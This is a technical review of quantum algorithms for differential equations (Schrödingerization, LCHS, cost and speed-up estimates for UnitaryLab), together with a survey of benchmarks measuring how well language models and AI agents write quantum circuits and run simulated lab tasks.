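The closest rival is linear combination of Hamiltonian simulation, or LCHS. An, Liu and Lin (2023), in *Linear combination of Hamiltonian simulation for nonunitary dynamics with optimal state preparation*, write decay as a weighted average of rotations:

e^(−at) = ∫ e^(−ikat)/(π(1 + k²)) dk.

The rotations all start out pointing the same way. The one for k = 0 stays still, while the others turn at different speeds, so over time they spread out and increasingly cancel. What remains is exactly e^(−at). A quantum computer can perform each rotation and combine them using an auxiliary register, again with some chance of failure.

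Those weights are the Fourier transform of e^(−|p|), so k is the same variable as the frequency η. *Optimal quantum simulation of linear non-unitary dynamics* (Low and Somma, Google, 2025) describes the two methods as almost equivalent. The original LCHS also had the problem with the corner, and *Quantum algorithm for linear non-unitary dynamics with near-optimal dependence on all parameters* (An, Childs and Lin, 2023) largely removed it by using better weights.

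Low and Somma rightly dispute the claim that smooth Schrödingerization is optimal. If a function's high frequencies fade exponentially, its values on one interval determine it everywhere. If such a function equals e^(−p) for all p > 0, it must also equal e^(−p) for p < 0, where it grows without limit. The high frequencies of the smooth curves from 2025 therefore fade more slowly than exponentially. At the rate Low and Somma give for the best of these curves, the highest frequency needed grows as the square of log(1/ε), which is about 190 for an error ε of one part in a million. That is still far smaller than a million, so most of the practical gain remains.

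Their own solution is to accept a function that approximates e^(−p) to within an error of ε. This reduces the growth to log(1/ε), and they estimate numerically that the method can be improved by at most another factor of about three. The Shanghai group now uses an approximate profile too. In *Quantum circuits of elastic wave equations via Schrödingerisation*, Jin and Zhang (2026) start from a smooth curve that matches e^(−p) to within the permitted error from about p = 0.5 onwards.

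Low and Somma proved that the usual way of reading p in Schrödingerization is less efficient than the LCHS arrangement, requiring at least 41% more rounds of amplification for the functions they compared. The difference is modest, and other considerations can outweigh it. For example, *Resource-efficient quantum simulation of transport phenomena via Hamiltonian embedding* (2026) uses Schrödingerization because it needs only a single circuit.

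An older approach divides time into steps as well as space. The values at all times then become the unknowns in one very large set of linear equations, which a quantum linear-system solver can solve. Versions of this approach work for some matrices that don't meet the conditions of LCHS and Schrödingerization. With those matrices, every pattern eventually decays, but some combinations of patterns grow for a while first. The table compares the methods on problems they can all handle, using the analyses of Low and Somma and of *On the Schrödingerization method for linear non-unitary dynamics with optimal dependence*. It leaves out constant factors and some logarithms. In the table, α is the size of the matrix.

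| Method | Queries to the matrix | Preparations of the initial state |
|---|---|---|
| Schrödingerization with the sharp peak | RαT/ε | R |
| Schrödingerization with an approximate smooth profile | RαT log(1/ε) | R |
| LCHS as improved by Low and Somma | RαT log(1/ε) | R |
| Linear-system solver with a Dyson series (a step-by-step expansion in time) | RαT log(αT/ε) log(1/ε) | RαT log(1/ε) |
| Time-marching (one short interval after another) | Rα²T² log(1/ε) | R |

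The last column matters when the starting data are complicated. With αT = 1,000 and an error of one in a million, the linear-system solver prepares the initial state roughly 14,000 times as often as Schrödingerization. UnitaryLab's main method is therefore competitive with the best known quantum methods for equations of this type, though it isn't the only good one.

### Heaters, boundaries and waves

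A rod with a heater inside obeys du/dt = Au + b, where b is the heat supplied. The standard method treats b as extra unknowns that never change, which gives a larger equation with no separate source. But Jin, Liu and Ma (2024) proved in *On Schrödingerization based quantum algorithms for linear dynamical systems with inhomogeneous terms* that the enlarged matrix has a pattern that grows. The peak of this pattern moves to the right and carries the meaningless left half into the region p > 0.

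They showed that the method still works if the computer reads p beyond the point the peak has reached. With a suitable scaling of b, that point is never beyond p = 0.5. Discarding results below 0.5 lowers the best possible success rate from 50% to about 18%, which a few more repetitions can make up for.

Researchers have also extended the method to Maxwell's equations, which describe electric and magnetic fields. In empty space these equations conserve energy and suit a quantum computer without changes, but realistic boundaries can make the problem non-unitary. Other extensions cover boundaries between materials, the Fokker–Planck equation for randomly jostled particles, and the backward heat equation, which is used to estimate an earlier temperature from a later one.

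The newest detailed circuits come from Jin and Zhang, who treat elastic waves, the vibrations that earthquakes send through rock. Their circuits allow constant sources and fixed, free or absorbing boundaries. They also use fewer gates for one of the most demanding parts of the circuits of Hu and colleagues. In the one-dimensional problem with a source, the part that links the solution to the extra variable takes at most two CNOTs per qubit of the p register, so seven qubits need about 14 per application. This is possible because the non-unitary part of that problem comes only from the source and has a very simple form.

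Jin and Zhang ran two tests with the UnitaryLab package on a noiseless simulator, so their results are direct evidence about the company's software. One test used 19 qubits to simulate a two-dimensional wave under a constant force on a 16 × 16 grid. With 128, 256 and 512 time steps, the error against the exact solution was 0.0215, 0.0108 and 0.0054, halving each time as the theory predicts. An ordinary method that also splits each time step had errors about 60% larger. When an ordinary computer solved the same converted equation without splitting it into steps, the error was 0.000007, so nearly all of the circuit's error came from the time steps rather than from the extra variable.

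The other test used 14 qubits and absorbing boundaries. The circuit's error was 0.039, against 0.035 for the ordinary methods. But the pulse stayed well away from both ends for the whole simulation, so the test shows that the boundary gates don't disturb a wave in the middle but doesn't measure how well they absorb one that reaches the boundary.

Both tests, like the published circuits, also assume the material is the same everywhere. Rock varies from place to place, which is why geologists have to search for oil or water. The general theory allows for this variation, but someone would have to design efficient circuits for it.

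Jin claims that version 1.0 covers all linear PDEs. The conversion does apply to all of them, but explicit circuits exist for far fewer, including those for heat flow, advection, Maxwell's equations, the Black–Scholes equation and elastic waves. *Structure-Preserving Quantum Method of Lines for Evolutionary PDEs with Mixed Boundary Conditions* (2026) notes that explicit quantum solvers still depend heavily on the particular problem. For an equation without an explicit circuit, an agent can't simply look up an efficient one.

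### Nonlinear equations

The proof covers only linear equations, in which doubling the starting values doubles the solution. If the decay rate a depended on u itself, the peak would have to slide at a speed set by u, but the quantum state at position p holds e^(−p)u, which is different at every point. Gates also act linearly on amplitudes, so they can't make the peak's speed depend on the size of an amplitude.

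Carleman linearization turns some nonlinear equations into linear ones by treating the powers of the unknown u as separate unknowns. For example, if du/dt = −u + u², then setting y₁ = u, y₂ = u² and y₃ = u³ gives dy₁/dt = −y₁ + y₂ and dy₂/dt = −2y₂ + 2y₃. Each equation is linear but includes the next power, so the chain never ends and the programmer has to cut it off somewhere. If u starts at 0.1, the higher powers are tiny and dropping them causes little error. If u starts at 2, both the true solution and its powers grow without limit. The method therefore suits systems in which damping is strong compared with the nonlinear part.

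Another option is to divide the work between a quantum computer and an ordinary one. *Hybrid quantum-classical algorithms for complex nonlinear partial differential equations with Ginzburg-Landau potential* (2026) studies equations whose solutions contain moving vortices and uses Schrödingerization for the linear systems that arise. To solve Kx = b, it simulates an artificial process that settles to x. In a hybrid scheme, the two computers have to exchange information, and if they exchange whole solutions, the readout problem recurs each time.

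Neither approach gives nonlinear equations the general guarantee that linear ones have. When Shanghai Jiao Tong University announced version 1.0, it anticipated more timely weather forecasts, but atmospheric equations are nonlinear because the wind carries its own momentum.

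## Cost estimates: how much faster the method could be

The speed-ups announced for version 1.0 are sixfold in three dimensions, 25,000-fold in five and a trillionfold in nine. These figures come from theory, and nobody has timed a quantum computer to check them. The Shanghai Municipal Government calls them "theoretical estimates", and 雍 says they come from theoretical verification. The announcement from Shanghai Jiao Tong University gives the grid size (128 values per side) but not the equation, the accuracy or the ordinary method used for comparison.

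An equation needs one dimension for every quantity that can vary independently, so it can have more than the three dimensions of physical space. The value of an option on five shares depends on five prices, and three interacting particles have nine coordinates between them. Uncertain material properties can also become extra dimensions, an approach that *Quantum algorithms for uncertainty quantification* (2022) applies to the heat equation.

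### What the figures imply

The announced gain grows by a factor of about 4,200 between three and five dimensions, or 65 per added dimension, and by a factor of 40 million between five and nine, or about 80 per added dimension. Growth by a similar factor with each dimension suggests that the university compared its method with a program that visits every point of a full grid. With 128 points per side, that grid has 2.1 million points in three dimensions, 34 billion in five and 9.2 billion billion in nine, so the program's work grows 128-fold with each added dimension.

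If the quantum cost stayed constant, the gain would also grow 128-fold with each added dimension. It grows more slowly, so the quantum cost must rise about fourfold from three to five dimensions and about sevenfold from five to nine. A cost proportional to the cube of the number of dimensions fits well. Matched to the published gain for five dimensions, it gives gains of 7 for three dimensions, 25,000 for five and 1.15 trillion for nine. The announcement doesn't include the calculation, so this scaling is an inference from the published figures.

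The closest published calculation comes from Hu and colleagues, who compared their circuit for the heat equation with ordinary time-stepping. A stable time step has to shrink with the square of the grid spacing h, so the ordinary program takes about 1/h² steps and updates 1/h^d points in each, where d is the number of dimensions. The circuit takes about d²/(h⁴ε³) gates, where ε is the permitted error. They found that if ε equals h, the circuit needs fewer operations only in more than five dimensions. With h at 1/128, and ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the circuit needs about 150,000 times as many operations as the ordinary program in three dimensions and 25 times as many in five. In nine dimensions, the ordinary program needs 3.3 million times as many operations as the circuit.

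These results are far from the announced ones. But Hu and colleagues also worked out that a smoother profile along the extra variable would reduce the ε³ to nearly ε. By the same arithmetic, the circuit would then be nine times slower in three dimensions, 655 times faster in five and 54 billion times faster in nine. The announced gains are still 18 to 54 times larger, but the missing constants could explain that gap. The university's figures therefore probably assume a smooth profile and a comparison with a full-grid method.

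These comparisons leave out the factor R³ in the circuit's gate bound, where R measures how much the solution has shrunk. In the test by Hu and colleagues, the height of a one-dimensional heat profile fell to about three-quarters of its initial value. The equivalent profile in nine dimensions would fall to 0.75⁹, or 7.5%, in the same time, which makes R about 13 and R³ about 2,400. R is far larger if all the heat starts at one grid point and spreads evenly over N points. It is then √N, or about three billion on the nine-dimensional grid. Even the best methods in the previous section, which need computation proportional to R, would lose nearly all of a trillionfold gain on that problem.

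### Getting data in and answers out

The gate counts above also leave out loading the starting data and reading out the answer. *End-to-End Quantum Algorithm for Differential Equations* (Bagherimehrab, Farooqi and colleagues, 2026) uses "end-to-end" for algorithms that include both.

Loading N unrelated numbers takes roughly N operations, which is as much work as visiting every grid point once. Bagherimehrab and colleagues explain that the data therefore need to be sparse, meaning mostly zeros, or to follow a pattern that a circuit with few operations can reproduce. A bell-shaped temperature profile qualifies because its average and width describe it completely. Irregular rock measurements from a seismic survey generally meet neither condition, and loading them could cancel the whole speed-up.

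Reading the answer has a similar limit. *High-precision quantum algorithms for partial differential equations* (2020) notes that even a quantum computer needs time proportional to N to output all N entries of a solution. A large speedup is therefore possible only for questions with short answers, such as the average temperature of one region.

The work required then depends on how precise that average has to be. For an error of ε, repeated runs need work proportional to 1/ε², or on the order of a million runs when ε is 0.1%. Amplitude estimation, a relative of the amplitude amplification described earlier, needs work proportional to 1/ε, or on the order of 1,000 uses of the circuit for the same error. However, it lengthens the computation by at least a factor of 1/ε, according to *The Fast for the Curious* (2025).

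As the required precision rises, the work grows much more slowly for ordinary solvers than for amplitude estimation. On a fixed grid, a good iterative solver removes a constant fraction of the remaining error in each round, so going from an error of 1% to one in a million takes about three times as many rounds. The same improvement multiplies the work of amplitude estimation by 10,000. Even a fast quantum solver is therefore better suited to rough answers.

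### Rivals that avoid the full grid

At eight bytes per value, the nine-dimensional grid would fill about 74 exabytes, or 74 million one-terabyte drives. Nobody would attempt this calculation by visiting every point, so a trillionfold gain over that approach is a poor guide to the gain over the methods people use in high dimensions.

Monte Carlo methods replace the grid with random samples. Heat spreads in the same way as particles taking random steps, so a program can simulate particles placed according to the starting temperatures and count how many end up in the region of interest. With 10,000 particles, the typical error in the measured fraction is at most half a percentage point, whether the problem has one dimension or nine. Going from three dimensions to nine perhaps triples the computation per sample, because each particle has nine coordinates to update instead of three, while it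 multiplies the number of points on the full grid by more than four trillion.

Sparse grids keep some of the structure of a full grid but leave out most of its points. They combine many small grids, each fine in some directions and coarse in the others. A standard sparse grid whose finest spacing is 1/128 has about 2,800 points in three dimensions, 19,000 in five and 243,000 in nine. If the solution is smooth, a sparse grid is nearly as accurate as the full grid, but it can lose that accuracy if the solution has sharp jumps that run diagonally across the grid.

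Tensor networks compress the solution instead. If a nine-dimensional function is a product of nine one-dimensional functions, 9 × 128 = 1,152 numbers describe it exactly. A tensor network extends this idea to functions whose variables depend on one another in a limited way. This makes tensor networks harder for a quantum solver to beat, because starting data that are easy to load into qubits are often easy to compress too. For example, a bell-shaped hot spot in a nine-dimensional box is easy to load if it is a product of nine one-dimensional profiles. But if the box is made of the same material throughout and has the same kind of boundary on every side, the heat equation keeps that product a product, so an ordinary laptop can solve nine one-dimensional heat equations and multiply the answers.

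Studies that find a large quantum gain often leave out these rivals. Wang, Adler and Hu (2026), in *Quantum-inspired methods for finite-element discretizations of the high-dimensional Poisson equation*, studied an equation for steady states, such as the final temperature of a heated object. They compared a quantum solver with the finite-element method, which divides the object into small cells. For an allowed error ε in d dimensions, the amount of ordinary computation grows as 1/ε^(d+1) with a standard solver and as 1/ε^d with multigrid, a faster technique that combines coarse and fine meshes. The amount of quantum computation grows as 1/ε³ in any dimension. Multigrid therefore matches the quantum growth rate in three dimensions, but in nine dimensions its own rate is 1/ε⁹.

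Wang and colleagues also proved that "quantum-inspired" programs can't close this gap. These are ordinary algorithms that imitate quantum ones by sampling entries of the matrix and the data. The proof is useful because such programs have eliminated supposed quantum advantages in other fields. But it applies only to programs that solve the equations of the mesh, so it doesn't rule out closing the gap with a random walk that never builds a mesh.

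### Ten ways to solve the heat equation

The most careful comparison for UnitaryLab's standard example is in *Quantum vs. classical algorithms for solving the heat equation* (Linden, Montanaro and Shao, 2020). It compares how five classical and five quantum methods find the total heat in a chosen region at a chosen time, to within ε and with at least 99% probability. It assumes every method already has access to the starting temperatures, so the time needed to load them doesn't count against the quantum methods.

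The table lists the exponent of 1/ε in the amount of computation each method needs, ignoring logarithmic factors. The values for five and nine dimensions come from the methods' general formulas. Methods marked with an asterisk work only for rectangular regions.

| Method | 1 dimension | 3 dimensions | 5 dimensions | 9 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: linear equations | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
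| Ordinary: time-stepping | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Ordinary: fast Fourier transform* | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary: random walk | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ordinary: fast random walk* | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Quantum: linear equations | 2.5 | 2.75 | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| Quantum: accelerated random walk | 1.75 | 2.25 | 2.75 | 3.75 |
| Quantum: Fourier transform* | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| Quantum: random walk with amplitude estimation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
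| Quantum: fast random walk with amplitude estimation* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The fast random walk saves time by sampling the combined result of many small steps at once, just as one can sample the number of heads in a thousand coin tosses without simulating each toss. Amplitude estimation then reduces the running time from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε. This quadratic speed-up is the largest gain Linden and colleagues found over the best ordinary method in any dimension. In one dimension, the ordinary Fourier transform is faster than every quantum method.

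The estimated speedup depends heavily on which ordinary method is used for comparison. For an error of 1% in nine dimensions, ignoring constant factors, time-stepping takes 100 billion operations, the ordinary fast random walk takes 10,000, and its quantum version takes 100. The quantum version is therefore a billion times faster than time-stepping but only 100 times faster than the ordinary fast random walk. The quantum linear-equation solver is about 300 times faster than time-stepping but around 30,000 times slower than the ordinary fast random walk.

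Schrödingerization came later, so it isn't in the table, but the gate bounds of Hu and colleagues allow a rough comparison. On the grid that Linden and colleagues used, where h² is proportional to ε, the circuit needs about 1/ε⁵ gates with the sharp peak and slightly more than 1/ε³ with a very smooth one, not counting readout. An ordinary random walk produces the final number in 1/ε³ operations. The best simulation methods from the previous section would do better than the circuit. For a smooth profile that hasn't shrunk much, they would need about 1/ε² gates including readout, the same scaling as the ordinary fast random walk. On an irregular region, where the fast random walk doesn't work, they could still be faster than the plain random walk by a factor of 1/ε.

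Heat may be an unusually easy case for Monte Carlo. The contributions of particles in a random walk add up, whereas those of different paths in a wave can have opposite signs and cancel, so a sampling program may need far more paths. *Fully quantum algorithmic framework for partial differential equation-constrained optimization* (2025) summarises earlier work on the wave equation, which found that a polynomial gain may be possible in a fixed number of dimensions, and an exponential one as the number of dimensions increases. A polynomial gain replaces one power of the problem size with a lower power. Similarly, for radar scattering, researchers first suggested an exponential quantum gain, but according to Linden and colleagues, others later argued that it was at most polynomial in fixed dimension.

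### The price of error correction

All these comparisons count operations, which assumes that a quantum gate takes as long as an addition on an ordinary chip. Gates on a fault-tolerant quantum computer, which corrects its own errors, are much slower. The computer spreads each reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones and repeatedly checks them for errors. *Nanostructure modelling with early fault tolerant quantum computers* (2026) uses 1,152 physical qubits for each logical one. Its main example, a problem in quantum physics, needs 794 logical qubits, or about 915,000 physical ones, and runs for 4.9 hours. A slower design needs about 503,000 physical qubits and runs for 8.65 hours.

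T gates, which are small fixed rotations that need specially prepared qubits, usually take up most of the running time. For calculating the energy of a molecule, *The Fast for the Curious* lists a billion T gates or similar operations, 2.2 million physical qubits and eight hours. That is about 35,000 gates per second. A modern graphics processor performs trillions of arithmetic operations per second, so even at one trillion it is about 30 million times faster per operation. Dividing UnitaryLab's gains by that factor turns the sixfold and 25,000-fold gains into large losses and reduces the trillionfold gain to about 35,000-fold, which is still a comparison with a full grid.

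The 16-temperature test by Hu and colleagues is a small problem, but it takes 1,000 time steps, each of which applies 191 blocks with at least four rotations per block. *Quantum Computing Technology Roadmaps and Capability Assessment for Scientific Computing* (2025) counts a general rotation as 100 T gates. The circuit would therefore need around 76 million T gates, and a single run would take 37 minutes at the speed above. An ordinary laptop would finish the same job in well under a second. Better circuits would narrow the gap, but they would have to cut the run time by a factor of more than 2,000 to close it.

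Three-dimensional problems are also small by current standards. Liu and Zhang report in *A Simple GPU-Accelerated Solver for the Schrödinger Operator* that one graphics processor can handle a billion grid values in less than a second when the equation separates by direction, as the heat equation does in a uniform box. The grid with 128 points in each direction has only 2.1 million values, so their scaling implies that it would take less than a millisecond. The quantum computer could perform about 35 T gates in that time.

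### Estimates for complete problems

Few researchers have estimated the full resources a quantum computer would need to solve a useful differential equation. The *Roadmaps* review collected estimates for more than 140 scientific applications, but none for differential equations. *Quantum algorithms for solving a drift-diffusion equation* (2025) studies particles that spread out while a current carries them along. Its circuits need 10 logical qubits for a 16-point line and 22 for a 32 × 32 grid, and even these small circuits would take longer to run than the lifetimes of current qubits.

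*An end-to-end quantum algorithm for nonlinear fluid dynamics with bounded quantum advantage* (Jennings, Korzekwa and colleagues, 2025) went much further. It used Carleman linearization, the method from the previous section that turns powers of the unknown into extra unknowns, and included the cost of extracting an answer. The team came from PsiQuantum, which is developing quantum computers, and Airbus, which wants to use them to design aircraft. Both companies would benefit from a better result, so the modest one they reported is fairly credible.

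The amount of computation depends on the Reynolds number, Re, which is high for turbulent flows and low for slow or viscous ones. In three dimensions, an ordinary simulation that resolves the smallest eddies takes work proportional to Re³. Jennings and colleagues proved that their quantum algorithm's work must grow at least as fast as Re^1.875, or Re^2.25 if it also calculates the drag on an object. Drag takes more work because it depends only on the fluid touching the object's surface, which accounts for a small part of the quantum state. In two dimensions, their simulations suggest that the work grows as Re^1.936 before readout, compared with Re^2.25 for an ordinary simulation. Calculating drag raises the quantum exponent to 2.311, which eliminates the advantage.

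The constants are a bigger obstacle. The algorithm repeatedly uses a circuit that encodes the flow equations, and each use takes roughly a million T gates in one dimension, 100 million in two and perhaps 10 billion in three. For a two-dimensional flow at Re = 100, the upper bound from Jennings and colleagues works out at 5.7 million uses. At 35,000 T gates per second, the calculation would take about 500 years. A laptop can run the corresponding ordinary simulation, about 32,000 updates to grid points, in a moment. Jennings and colleagues expect that better compilation could cut the quantum runtime by a few orders of magnitude, but even a thousandfold cut would leave a calculation that takes about six months.

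The quantum method should gain on the ordinary one as problems get larger, but only slowly. Even if each use of the circuit took no longer than one ordinary update, the upper bound on the quantum method's run time wouldn't fall below the ordinary method's run time until the Reynolds number was above a billion. An airliner's wing operates in the tens of millions. In one test with a pair of vortices, adding more Carleman terms stopped helping at a Reynolds number of about 400. The flows large enough to justify a quantum computer may therefore be too turbulent for the method.

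Bagherimehrab and colleagues found a more promising case in biochemistry. Their equation gives the electric potential around a molecule in salty water, which researchers use to study how proteins bind to possible drugs. The grid can need a very large number of points to show the atoms, but the energy may need only moderate accuracy, so 1/ε can stay small. The number of operations their algorithm needs to compute the energy, including loading and readout, grows only with powers of the logarithm of the number of grid points. The problem is linear and three-dimensional, which makes it closer to everyday science than most high-dimensional examples.

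That is an exponential improvement over known ordinary methods for the same grid equations, but it describes how computation grows with grid size and doesn't give a running time. For a billion grid points, the base-2 logarithm is about 30. If the number of gates were the fifth power of that, for illustration, the circuit would need about 24 million gates and take nearly 12 minutes at the speed above. An ordinary solver might need a few seconds. The quantum circuit could be faster on much larger grids. Bagherimehrab and colleagues present their work as a foundation for assessing practical advantage.

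### When a large gain is plausible

The strongest argument for Schrödingerization concerns equations with many dimensions. *Quantum simulation of a class of highly-oscillatory transport equations via Schrödingerisation* (2025) points out that the number of dimensions affects the amount of quantum computation only through logarithms and the number of non-zero entries in each row of the matrix. The computation an ordinary grid method needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The paper also rightly stresses memory, since the nine-dimensional grid fits into 63 qubits, plus those for the extra variable. A random walk needs little memory too, but it doesn't work for every equation.

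They can also choose questions with short answers. *Hybrid quantum-classical algorithms for complex nonlinear partial differential equations with Ginzburg-Landau potential* looks for an advantage in the linear part of the calculation when the user wants only a fixed number of summary values. Even an ideal ordinary grid solver has to visit every point, while the work a quantum computer must do grows with powers of a logarithm. *From Promise to Practice* (2026) also expects high-degree polynomial gains under favourable assumptions, if computers can prepare the inputs and extract the relevant quantities efficiently.

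A large gain is therefore plausible when the starting data have a short description, the user needs only a few numbers at moderate accuracy, and the solution doesn't shrink much. The problem must also be hard for random sampling, sparse grids and tensor networks. *A Quantum Algorithm for the Finite Element Method* (2025) quotes an earlier assessment that favours high-dimensional problems and those whose solutions have large higher derivatives (sharp or rapidly changing detail). Waves in many strongly interacting variables could meet all these conditions, but the gain would have to outweigh a roughly 30-million-fold slowdown per operation. A smooth heat problem in three dimensions, which a new user might type into UnitaryLab, meets hardly any of the conditions.

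## Controlled tests: how well language models write quantum circuits

Every estimate in the previous section assumes that the circuit matches the user's problem, which in UnitaryLab 2.0 depends partly on a language model. Since 2024, researchers have measured how well such models write quantum programs, mostly by giving them fixed exercises and running their answers on a simulator.

### How the tests work

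Cruz-Benito and Faro (2026) describe a typical procedure in *Qiskit QuantumKatas*. Each of their 350 tasks consists of a written prompt, a correct solution and a test program. One of the easiest requires a function that swaps a qubit's two amplitudes, which takes a single gate. Their software extracts the Python code from the model's reply, runs it for up to 30 seconds, and compares the simulated state or the measurement results with the expected ones.

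A program can give the right measurement results and still be wrong. Seefried, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap*, give an example from a set of 117 tasks. The circuit has to produce the readings 011 and 100 equally often, with amplitudes of +0.707 and −0.707. If a model makes both amplitudes positive, each reading still appears half the time. But the sign affects later results if more gates follow, because it determines which amplitudes cancel.

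This mistake shows up in the fidelity, which measures how close a state is to its target. When the amplitudes are real numbers, one multiplies each amplitude by the matching target amplitude, adds the products and squares the total. A perfect match gives 1. For the circuit with the wrong sign, the products add up to 0.707 × 0.707 − 0.707 × 0.707 = 0, so its fidelity is 0, the lowest possible score, even though its measurement results are perfect.

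Most mistakes fall in between. In another task, four readings should each have had a probability of 0.25, but a model's circuit gave them 0.125, 0.125, 0.5 and 0.25. If those uneven probabilities were the only error, the fidelity could have been about 0.92. Seefried and colleagues measured 0.21, so the circuit must also have had other faults, such as wrong signs.

*QuanBench* (2025) extends the idea from single states to whole circuits. Its "process fidelity" compares a circuit's complete operation with that of the correct solution, so it can't score 1 by working for only one input.

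### Counting successes

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so evaluators often collect several. The usual score, pass@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. If c out of n attempts passed, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose a model makes five attempts and two pass. Its pass@1 is 40%. There are ten ways to choose three attempts, and only one of them leaves out both correct answers, so pass@3 is 90%.

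A high pass@3 helps only users who can tell which attempt is correct. Users without quantum training usually can't, so pass@1 is a better guide to what they would get.

Asking again may not help much either. On the easiest set that Seefried and colleagues used, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 98.7% on both pass@1 and pass@5, because it either solved a task all five times or failed it all five times. An agent that gives the same answer five times may be repeating a mistake.

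### Scores since 2024

The first widely used benchmarks appeared in 2024. Qiskit HumanEval has 151 short programming tasks, and QCircuitBench has more than 120,000 data points covering 25 algorithms. One of IBM's Granite models, after extra training on Qiskit code, achieved an early leading score of 46.5% on Qiskit HumanEval, according to *Revisiting Quantum Code Generation* (Novo, Bastidas-Jossa and colleagues, 2026).

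By October 2026 the best models could solve nearly all of those tasks. Seefried and colleagues, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, tested 15 models on 530 tasks from five sets. Two of the sets are the standard and hard versions of Qiskit HumanEval. The standard prompts include the first lines of the program, such as the line that loads Qiskit. The hard prompts describe the same tasks in words, and the model must write the whole program. The table gives pass@1 for some of the models.

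| Model | Standard version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 98.7% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 97.6% | 58.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 70.7% | 56.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 71.7% | 44.1% |
| Mistral Small, trained further on Qiskit | 67.2% | 23.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B (Google, small open model) | 65.2% | 0.1% |

Part of the drop has little to do with quantum knowledge. Without the opening lines, one model wrote a valid-looking program for Cirq, a different quantum kit, and the test software couldn't evaluate it. Still, the hard version is closer to how UnitaryLab is used, because its users won't supply opening lines. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Gemini on the hard tasks isn't statistically significant after accounting for the many comparisons between models.

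Seefried and colleagues also wrote 96 new tasks that resemble small research projects. Fifteen of them involve simulating many interacting particles and finding where their behaviour changes. These are probably the closest to UnitaryLab's work, since the model has to set up a physical system, simulate it and interpret the output. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 32.0%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 13.3%.

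Cruz-Benito and Faro, who work at IBM, found a similar weakness. They tested 16 models with seven prompt styles over 39,200 runs, and the models' best scores ranged from 32.3% to 83.1%. On average, the models passed 82.1% of the time on Simon's algorithm, a textbook method for finding a hidden pattern, but only 34.4% of the time when they had to turn a logic puzzle into a form a quantum search could handle.

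UnitaryLab's prepared tools handle the known algorithms, which language models already write fairly well. But the model still has to turn the user's problem into something the algorithm can use, and models score low on that step.

### Mistakes in the tests themselves

Published scores should be read with some caution. Seefried and colleagues first gave GPT-6 Astra 0% on one group of their new tasks because the scoring program checked for exact quantities that the prompts never mentioned. When they removed those checks, the same answers scored 94.1%.

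Wrong programs could also pass, because the evaluator for the 117-task version of *QuanBench* loaded its test scripts without running the tests inside them. Claude Opus 4.6 got credit for one circuit that didn't perform the required gate. Another set, QCoder, uses a language model as the judge, which passed one answer and failed another with exactly the same text.

Even a limit on output length can change a model's score. Seefried and colleagues recorded 46.5% for GPT-5 on the standard Qiskit tasks, while Novo and colleagues recorded 60.3%. In the Oak Ridge runs, GPT-5 returned no code in 42% of attempts, almost always because it reached the maximum length before it started writing any. A gap of ten points between two studies may therefore not reflect any difference between the models.

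### From a matrix to gates

*Aligning Quantum Operators with Large Language Models* (Feris, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from IBM and the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab, tested the narrower skill of finding a sequence of gates that performs a four-qubit operation, given the operation's matrix. The researchers started with a small language model of 3 billion parameters and trained it on millions of random circuits. The model processes the matrix, converted to a 256 × 256 grid of numbers, much as other models process an image. It picks one gate, ordinary software calculates what remains of the operation, and the cycle repeats.

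An attempt succeeded if its fidelity to the target matrix was at least 0.999. On 2,000 new circuits of up to 15 gates, the model succeeded 87.9% of the time on its first try and 99.4% of the time with up to 80 tries. For the longest circuits, the extra tries raised the success rate from 57.2% to 94.9%. Extra tries help here because the target matrix is known, so software can calculate the fidelity of every attempt and keep the best. SynthetiQ, a conventional search program, solved 62.7% of the circuits and none of those with 13 or more gates.

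The method does not scale easily because each extra qubit makes the grid 16 times larger. The 12-qubit heated rod from earlier sections would need about 280 trillion numbers. On random four-qubit operations, which usually have no short circuit, the model fell far short of 0.999. The study is good evidence that a language model can learn to compile small circuits, but someone has to know the right matrix first, whereas a UnitaryLab user starts with a sentence.

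### Agents in a simulated laboratory

In *Evaluating Verified Autonomy in Quantum Engineering*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on quantum-laboratory work. The 17 systems came from eight companies, and their pass rates fell steadily from 78% to 3%, with no clear break between groups. The headline of 新智元's October 2026 report on the test, *全球17大顶级AI实验室大逃杀！惨遭集体翻车，GPT-5.6与Opus断层领先*, instead refers to 17 top AI laboratories and puts GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus far ahead of the rest.

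The benchmark has 49 tasks in a virtual laboratory, 39 of them graded pass or fail. The agents choose experiments, run them on simulated equipment and submit a conclusion. They had three attempts at each task, with three hours per attempt. The grader recalculates reported numbers from the logged data, so an agent gets no credit for a number it never measured.

One task includes misleading advice of a kind that any laboratory might have. The advice, written in a notebook, is to reuse an old calibration of the error-correction software, but the planned operation joins several groups of qubits and creates new errors along the join. The best agents ignored the advice and measured the joined system.

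The agents failed 1,510 of their 1,989 attempts at the pass-or-fail tasks. In 937 of those failures, they never submitted an answer, mostly because they were still experimenting when time ran out. Their successes were also inconsistent. Each system tried each task three times, and of the 663 system-task pairs, 249 had at least one pass but only about 85 had three.

Much of this work involves operating equipment, which UnitaryLab's agents don't have to do. The simulation tasks are more relevant, and they were the hardest group, with a 15% pass rate overall. The top three systems passed 64% of their attempts at these tasks, and the other 14 passed 4%. The choice of language model therefore matters a great deal, but Youshu hasn't named the one it uses.

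### What raises the scores

Novo and colleagues, at the quantum software company QCentroid, compared several ways of helping a model with the 151 standard Qiskit tasks. They added relevant documentation to the prompt, then also let the model run its code and fix errors.

| Model | Prompt alone | With documentation | With one repair | With up to five repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.9% | 70.9% | 80.8% | 85.4% |
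| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.5% | 64.9% | 79.5% | 81.5% |
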